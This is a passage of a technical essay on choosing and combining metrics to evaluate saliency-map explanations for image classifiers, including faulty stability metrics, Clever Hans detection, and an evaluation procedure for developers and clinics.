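| Plain gradient | .536 | .435 | .282 | .461 | .168 |
| Guided Backpropagation | .551 | .470 | .384 | .990 | .041 |
| Integrated Gradients | .557 | .458 | .286 | .516 | .116 |
| Grad-CAM | **.754** | .577 | .430 | .013 | .013 |
| CEBP | .709 | **.582** | .397 | .226 | .021 |
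| Occlusion | .512 | .389 | .308 | −.099 | .014 |
| RISE | .750 | .217 | **.434** | **−.239** | **.002** |

Spearman's rank correlation shows how similarly two columns order the methods. If $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks, then for seven methods

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{7(7^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{56}$$

Insertion and stability rank four of the seven methods identically. Their ranks for Guided Backpropagation and CEBP each differ by one place, and their ranks for occlusion differ by two, so $\sum d^2 = 6$ and $\rho = 0.89$. The next table gives all ten correlations, computed after reversing the last two columns so that higher is better in every column.

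| | IoSR | Insertion | Class sensitivity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | .36 | .79 | .29 | .57 |
| IoSR | | .11 | −.46 | −.18 |
| Insertion | | | .57 | .89 |
| Class sensitivity | | | | .82 |

Once we know the insertion scores, stability adds little to the ranking of these methods. Grad-CAM, RISE and CEBP produce fairly smooth maps, while the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients produce noisy ones. Smoothness makes a map more stable, and it may also raise the insertion score because a smooth map restores connected regions of the photograph early. Faithful maps aren't necessarily stable in general, since the two metrics could rank methods differently if one were noisy but faithful, or smooth but unfaithful.

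IoSR adds the most information, since its correlations with the other four scores are all low or negative. Class sensitivity also adds information, despite its correlation of 0.82 with stability. Guided Backpropagation ranks fifth on stability and seventh on class sensitivity, a small difference. But its class sensitivity score of 0.990 means it produces almost the same map for any class, which should rule it out for most uses. Rank correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether an evaluator can drop a pass-or-fail check.

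The correlation between IoSR and class sensitivity is −0.46 if we treat RISE's class sensitivity score of −0.239 as better than Grad-CAM's 0.013, but a negative score isn't necessarily better than zero. If we instead rank the methods by how close their class sensitivity scores are to zero, the correlation is 0.11.

Seven methods is a very small sample for drawing any of these conclusions. A correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the ten correlations is significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The pointing game's correlation of 0.36 with IoSR has a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.9. The methods are also related to one another, so they provide less evidence than seven unrelated ones would.

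### One method behind the disagreement

RISE ranks second on the pointing game and last on IoSR. Excluding it raises the correlation between these two scores from 0.36 to 0.89, and the correlation between insertion and IoSR from 0.11 to 0.77, so nearly all the apparent independence of IoSR comes from this one method.

The pointing game and IoSR are both meant to measure localisation, but they can disagree without either being faulty, because the pointing game uses only the map's peak, while IoSR also penalises highlighting outside the object. Li and colleagues introduced IoSR for this reason, and they describe RISE's maps as dispersed. They suspect that RISE's random masks produce images unlike the training data, and that its scores therefore partly reflect how the model responds to unfamiliar input.

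Another possible cause is that RISE gives irrelevant pixels the classifier's average score instead of zero. Suppose the score for "dog" averages 0.4 over all the masks and 0.7 over the masks that leave the dog visible. RISE gives the dog 0.7 and an irrelevant patch of grass 0.4, because hiding the grass doesn't change the average. IoSR counts every pixel above half the maximum, here 0.35, as salient, so the whole picture counts. If the dog fills a fifth of the picture, IoSR is 0.20. If we subtract 0.4 from every pixel, only the dog is above half the new maximum, and IoSR is 1.

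Subtracting a saliency map's minimum value doesn't change its pointing game or insertion scores, because they depend only on how the pixels rank. Unless Li and colleagues rescaled the maps to start at zero, RISE's low IoSR may partly reflect the minimum values of its maps. Anyone using a threshold should test a second one, or subtract the map's minimum first, before concluding that a method highlights too much.

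Whether two metrics are redundant also depends on what the evaluator is ranking. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan) ranked 195 ImageNet classifiers by how well their saliency maps matched boxes around the objects. IoU and the pointing game gave similar rankings (correlation 0.902), and Bang and colleagues consider them interchangeable for comparing models. Part of this agreement probably comes from the gap between convolutional networks and transformers, which scored lower. The result doesn't carry over to comparing saliency methods, whose maps differ much more in shape.

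### Two stability metrics in reverse order

The satellite-image study by Klotz and colleagues contains a clearer case of a faulty metric. They used two metrics for each of five properties and scored five saliency methods and a map of random numbers. Of the two stability metrics, average sensitivity takes the mean change in the map under slight noise, relative to the size of the image's values, and the local Lipschitz estimate takes the largest change relative to the noise. On the dataset DeepGlobe, with scores converted so that higher is better, the results were:

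| Map | Average sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | .41 | 1.00 |
| LRP | .61 | .99 |
| LIME | .66 | .56 |
| Grad-CAM | .68 | .96 |
| Occlusion | .69 | .43 |
| Random numbers | .84 | .78 |

On one dataset, the rankings of the five real methods by average sensitivity and by the local Lipschitz estimate have a correlation of −0.9. On the other two datasets, the correlation is about −0.2 and −0.5. DeepLIFT ranks last on average sensitivity and first on the local Lipschitz estimate on all three datasets. Both metrics are meant to measure stability, so it would be a mistake to report them as two independent views of it.

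The control map, made of random numbers, got the best average sensitivity on two of the three datasets, so that metric is hard to defend as a way of choosing a method. Klotz and colleagues explain this result by noting that the average difference between one set of uniform random numbers and another stays fairly constant. The local Lipschitz estimate is better but still questionable, because random numbers also scored better than LIME and occlusion on it for DeepGlobe.

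A reliability check alone would not have caught this. Klotz and colleagues also tested whether each metric's scores hold steady under minor disturbances and change under disruptive ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the local Lipschitz estimate scored highest of the ten metrics at 0.79, followed by average sensitivity at 0.68. The researchers warn that reliability doesn't imply validity, and their own results for the random map illustrate this.

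### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Combining two metrics can answer a question that neither can answer alone. A faithfulness score, for example, helps to show whether a low localisation score is due to the model or the map:

| | High faithfulness score | Low faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Map on the object | the model probably used the object | the map looks right but may not reflect the model |
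| Map off the object | the model may have used something else | the map is probably poor and says little about the model |

Li and colleagues used this to search for correct predictions made for the wrong reasons. They call these Clever Hans cases, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's gestures. The search keeps an image $I$ only if it meets three conditions:

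$$f_c(I) > \theta_c, \qquad \text{localisation}(I) < \theta_l, \qquad \text{faithfulness}(I) > \theta_f$$

The first condition selects confident predictions, the second selects maps that miss the object, and the third discards maps that don't seem to reflect the model. The user sets the three thresholds. Li and colleagues applied the search to a ResNet50, using Grad-CAM to produce the maps, the pointing game to measure localisation and insertion to measure faithfulness.

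The search found "person" photographs in which the map highlighted a horse or a motorbike. In a second dataset, the network predicted "tennis racket" from the tennis court, "baseball glove" from the player's outfit and "skis" from the ski poles. All the published examples had a pointing game score of zero. The search produces a short list of maps to inspect, so nobody has to look at every map.

A saliency map can suggest that a model relies on an object's surroundings, but this needs to be confirmed. Suppose the map for "tennis racket" highlights the court. A high insertion score shows that the court is enough to produce the prediction, but the racket might also be enough by itself, in which case the model doesn't depend on the court. Covering the court in some pictures and the racket in others would help to settle this, and so would finding an empty court that the model labels "tennis racket".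 Li and colleagues found this kind of confirmation for "person" in a picture of a motorbike with nobody on it.

Small objects can also cause false alarms, because Grad-CAM's map has 7 × 7 cells on this network and each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. A baseball glove can be smaller than one cell, so the peak could narrowly miss its box even if the network used the glove. Checking how far the peak lies from the box would remove many of these false alarms.

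Bang and colleagues applied the localisation half of this idea to whole models. They added a small coloured square to pictures of handwritten digits. One network was trained with a different colour for each digit, and another with random colours. Both were over 98% accurate when the colours matched the digits. The peak of the gradient map fell on the digit in 4.8% of pictures for the first network and 69.9% for the second. With random colours, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1%, which confirms that it had relied on the square.

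An experiment on smiling faces shows why a low localisation score is weak evidence of a bad cue without further tests. Three networks trained in the same way on balanced data all recognised smiles with 92–93% accuracy. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which used the nose area more. A person can see a smile in the cheeks and around the nose, so the third network isn't necessarily relying on a bad cue, but a developer who had marked only the mouth as correct might have discarded it. Looking for low localisation scores also can't reveal a bad cue inside the marked area, such as when a classifier recognises apples only by their red colour.

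### A procedure for choosing the metrics

The first four steps below come before any scoring, so that the results can't influence the choice of metrics.

1. Name the use and write the claim in one sentence, such as "these maps show which part of the photograph the classifier relied on".
2. List the properties that the claim needs. Decide which ones are requirements that a method passes or fails, and which ones will rank the methods that pass.
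3. Pick one metric for each property, and avoid metrics that work like one of the methods. Add a second metric for the same property only as a check, and choose one that works differently.
4. Fix the network, the images, the class to explain, the replacement values, the noise level, the thresholds and the pass marks. Save them in a dated file.
5. Score control maps with the real ones. If a useless map beats most of the real methods on a metric, don't use that metric to rank them, and say so in the report.
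6. Remove the methods that fail a requirement and compare the rest score by score.
7. Report every metric chosen in step 3, with the spread across images and the share of images on which each method beats its closest rival. For each disagreement, say whether the two metrics measure different properties or whether one may be faulty.
8. Add a study with people if the claim is about people.

Pass marks are hard to set because few metrics have a natural one. The best control map's score is a reasonable minimum, since a faithfulness metric gives no evidence for a method that does no better on it than an edge detector.

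Caicedo and colleagues (2026) follow several of these steps. They consider no metric neutral between families of methods, so they report several and describe the bias of each. They tested all methods on the same 200 images for each combination of network and dataset, so the methods can be compared image by image. Eigen-CAM, which builds its map from the main pattern of variation in the feature maps, had the most concentrated maps in every setting reported but the lowest average score on patch deletion, 0.582 against 0.614 for Grad-CAM. The two metrics measure different properties, so these results don't conflict, but a reader who saw only the concentration scores would have picked the method with the least evidence of faithfulness.

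Caicedo and colleagues also disclose that they tuned their method on the same collection of images that the test images came from. They argue that this can't have helped much because their method still scored slightly below Grad-CAM. That doesn't follow, since it might have scored even lower on fresh images. But the disclosure lets readers judge the problem for themselves.

### A developer and a clinic

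The same procedure leads to different metrics for a developer debugging the wolf classifier and for a clinic that wants to show doctors saliency maps of chest X-rays.

| | Developer | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the map shows what the classifier used | the map helps doctors make better decisions |
| Requirements | changes with the class and the weights | the same, and stays steady under the noise of the clinic's own scanners |
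| Faithfulness | patch deletion with two replacement values, and a planted mark | patch deletion, reported for each finding |
| Localisation | a filter for suspicious pictures | comparison with radiologists' masks, with other radiologists as the yardstick |
| People | none at first | doctors working with the map on the screen |

The developer should use localisation to look for right answers given for wrong reasons, not to rank methods. A method that always highlights the animal would rank first even if the network relied on the snow. To test whether a method can find a shortcut in this kind of picture at all, the developer can add a mark to the images and compare the method's saliency maps for two networks, one trained where the mark predicts the label and one trained where it doesn't.

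Speed matters to the developer as well. Klotz and colleagues measured an average of 0.12 seconds for Grad-CAM and 28.63 seconds for LIME. If these times are per image, searching 10,000 photographs would take 20 minutes with Grad-CAM and more than three days with LIME. The developer could sensibly search with Grad-CAM, then examine the 50 most suspicious photographs with LIME.

The best final evidence that the classifier relies on snow comes from testing it on wolves standing on grass and huskies standing in snow. The developer doesn't need a study with people to establish this. Once the maps have suggested what to test, the experiment doesn't depend on any saliency metric.

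The main danger for the clinic is a persuasive but wrong map. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) separates the technical correctness of an explanation from how effectively it reaches the user. An incorrect explanation can do harm if it is effective, and producing a correct one is wasted effort if it is not. The clinic should therefore check faithfulness before any doctor sees a map, and stop if the maps fail.

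Averaging scores across findings would mislead the clinic. In the CheXlocalize benchmark, Grad-CAM overlapped the masks better than the radiologists did for two findings, but far worse for lung lesions. The clinic may be right to approve the maps only for certain findings, and it needs separate results for each finding to support that decision.

The study with doctors has to include cases the model gets wrong, and report them separately, to detect saliency maps that only make doctors agree with the model more often. It should test only the one or two methods that have already passed the other checks.

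Sarpong and Commey see an emerging consensus for medical uses. It favours methods that provably satisfy certain axioms, such as scores adding up to the change in output, along with documented randomisation tests, several saliency methods side by side and evaluation with domain experts. The preference for axioms is debatable, because a proof that the scores add up doesn't guarantee that they fall in the right place. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods against the radiologists' masks, even though it doesn't satisfy that axiom at the level of pixels and Integrated Gradients does.

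Showing several methods side by side also needs preparation, because doctors can't be expected to know why two maps differ. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output for the same kind of feature, then comparing their baselines and measuring the approximation error in each. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. The clinic's engineers should run these checks before the study, so that doctors don't have to choose between two maps that measure different things.

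### The July 2026 checklist

Sarpong and Commey also published a ten-item checklist in July 2026 for papers that use saliency methods:

| Items | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | the model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the map is drawn; the baseline |
| 4–5 | what it means for a feature to be absent; the path or sampling method |
| 6–7 | which axioms hold; approximation error, sample size and random seeds |
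| 8 | the result of at least one randomisation test |
| 9 | at least one faithfulness metric and at least one stability metric |
| 10 | known failures that could affect this use |

The checklist is better than the procedure above at recording how authors made a map. Item 2, for example, covers smoothing, thresholds and the removal of negative scores. These choices can change a metric's result, as they did for RISE's IoSR, and papers often don't report them.

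Sarpong and Commey's ten-item list requires less evidence about the metrics. No item requires control maps, settings fixed in advance or the spread of scores across images, and the evidence items leave out localisation and studies with people. Elsewhere in the paper, Sarpong and Commey advise using several diverse metrics and reporting disagreements, but researchers could complete all ten items without doing so.

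One of the checklist's two sample reports describes Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50, with a blurred baseline and 200 steps along the path. It gives an insertion score of 0.74 and a maximum sensitivity of 0.18 for a noise radius of 0.02. Another team could reproduce most of this, which is the checklist's purpose. But a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good without the score of an edge detector or another method on the same images. Comparing the sensitivity with the 0.116 that Li and colleagues reported for Integrated Gradients would be meaningless, because their radius was ten times as large and the maps may be on different scales.

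The two lists work best together because the checklist describes the map well enough for others to reproduce it, and the procedure produces evidence for choosing one method over another. Sarpong and Commey propose their list to authors and reviewers, and it has no official standing.

### More metrics, more chances to win

Measuring more properties gives authors more scores to choose from. Suppose seven methods are equally good and each metric picks its winner at random. The chance that a particular method comes first on at least one of $k$ independent metrics is

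$$1 - \left(\frac{6}{7}\right)^k$$

If seven equally good methods are compared on independent metrics, each method has a 54% chance of ranking first on at least one of five metrics, and a 95% chance with twenty. In Li and colleagues' table, three different methods could claim a first place. This is a serious problem, but using a single metric doesn't avoid it, because researchers can try several in private and publish one. Choosing the metrics in advance and reporting all of them protects better against this.

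Even an honest choice of one metric per property can decide the winner. If we rank the seven methods by their average place on insertion, class sensitivity, stability and one localisation metric, the result depends on that last metric:

| Localisation metric | Grad-CAM's average place | RISE's average place |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 2.00 | **1.25** |
| IoSR | **2.25** | 2.50 |

Averages also hide failures. Guided Backpropagation draws nearly the same map for every class, yet its average rank across all five scores is 4.8, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 5.2. Klotz and colleagues also averaged their ten metrics, and Grad-CAM came first, but the average included two metrics on which random numbers did best on at least two of the three datasets. Grad-CAM still came first when they averaged only the most reliable metric for each property, which makes the result more convincing.

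A reader can often avoid averages by checking whether one method beats another on every score. In Li and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM beats the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients on all five scores, so a reader who cares only about these scores has no reason to choose any of those three. The choice between the remaining methods, Grad-CAM, RISE, CEBP and occlusion, depends on the use. For example, RISE suits noisy images, and CEBP suits uses that call for little highlighting outside the object.

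This comparison becomes less decisive as the number of metrics grows, because a method needs a better score on only one metric to avoid being beaten on all of them. In Li and colleagues' pasted-object test on ResNet50, for example, the plain gradient wrongly favoured the irrelevant object in 0.5% of images, against 9% for Grad-CAM. If that score is included, Grad-CAM no longer beats the plain gradient on every metric. Evaluators should therefore include only metrics for properties that the use requires, even when other metrics take no extra work.

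### Flaws that several metrics share

Agreement between metrics is weak evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Deletion, insertion and AOPC all test the model on altered images, and the strange look of these images can distort all three scores. A paper that reports them as three separate confirmations therefore has little more evidence than a paper that reports one. In LATEC, the metrics that ignored the position of pixels agreed almost perfectly and were probably all wrong in the same way.

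Klotz and colleagues found that two faithfulness metrics had related problems with satellite images. If forest covers the whole scene, removing a few important patches leaves plenty of forest, so the prediction barely changes whether or not the saliency map is faithful. Localisation metrics fail on the same images because a mask that covers the whole image gives any map a perfect score. Two metrics for different properties can therefore both be uninformative on the same images, and adding a third kind may not help.

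The best remedy is to include one test whose result doesn't depend on removing pixels or drawing boxes, such as a planted mark with a second network or a check with scrambled weights. An evaluator can also exclude images on which a metric cannot give a meaningful score, if the plan includes the rule for excluding them.

### Whether a universal set can exist

Li and colleagues end their comparison by doubting that one set of metrics could evaluate all explanation methods. They think a fair comparison is possible only for a fixed scenario and model, and that good metrics would need to draw on how people understand explanations. Sokol and Vogt also think a single formula for evaluation is unlikely to exist. They point out that researchers often ignore the context in which people use an explanation, which helps explain why user studies contradict each other.

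Their alternative resembles software testing. Engineers test each component separately, then groups of components, then the whole system, and finally check whether it meets users' needs. For saliency maps, this would mean testing the scores with functional metrics and the display with people, then testing the complete tool where it will be used. If the tool fails, the earlier tests help show which part caused the failure.

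Sokol and Vogt hope that this will also save money, because a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation would need only technical tests. Relying on technical tests alone is risky for saliency maps. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation both produce heatmaps, but participants in Kares and colleagues' study estimated the classifier's accuracy better with Grad-CAM. Results from people who used one kind of heatmap may not apply to another, particularly if one shows broad areas of colour and the other shows fine lines.

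If every team chose its own metrics, nobody could compare results between papers. A small common set would allow some comparison, even if it were not universal. Sarpong and Commey's minimum of one randomisation test, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric is a reasonable start, provided that authors use the same settings and control maps. Each team could then add the localisation test, planted mark or user study needed to support its own claim.
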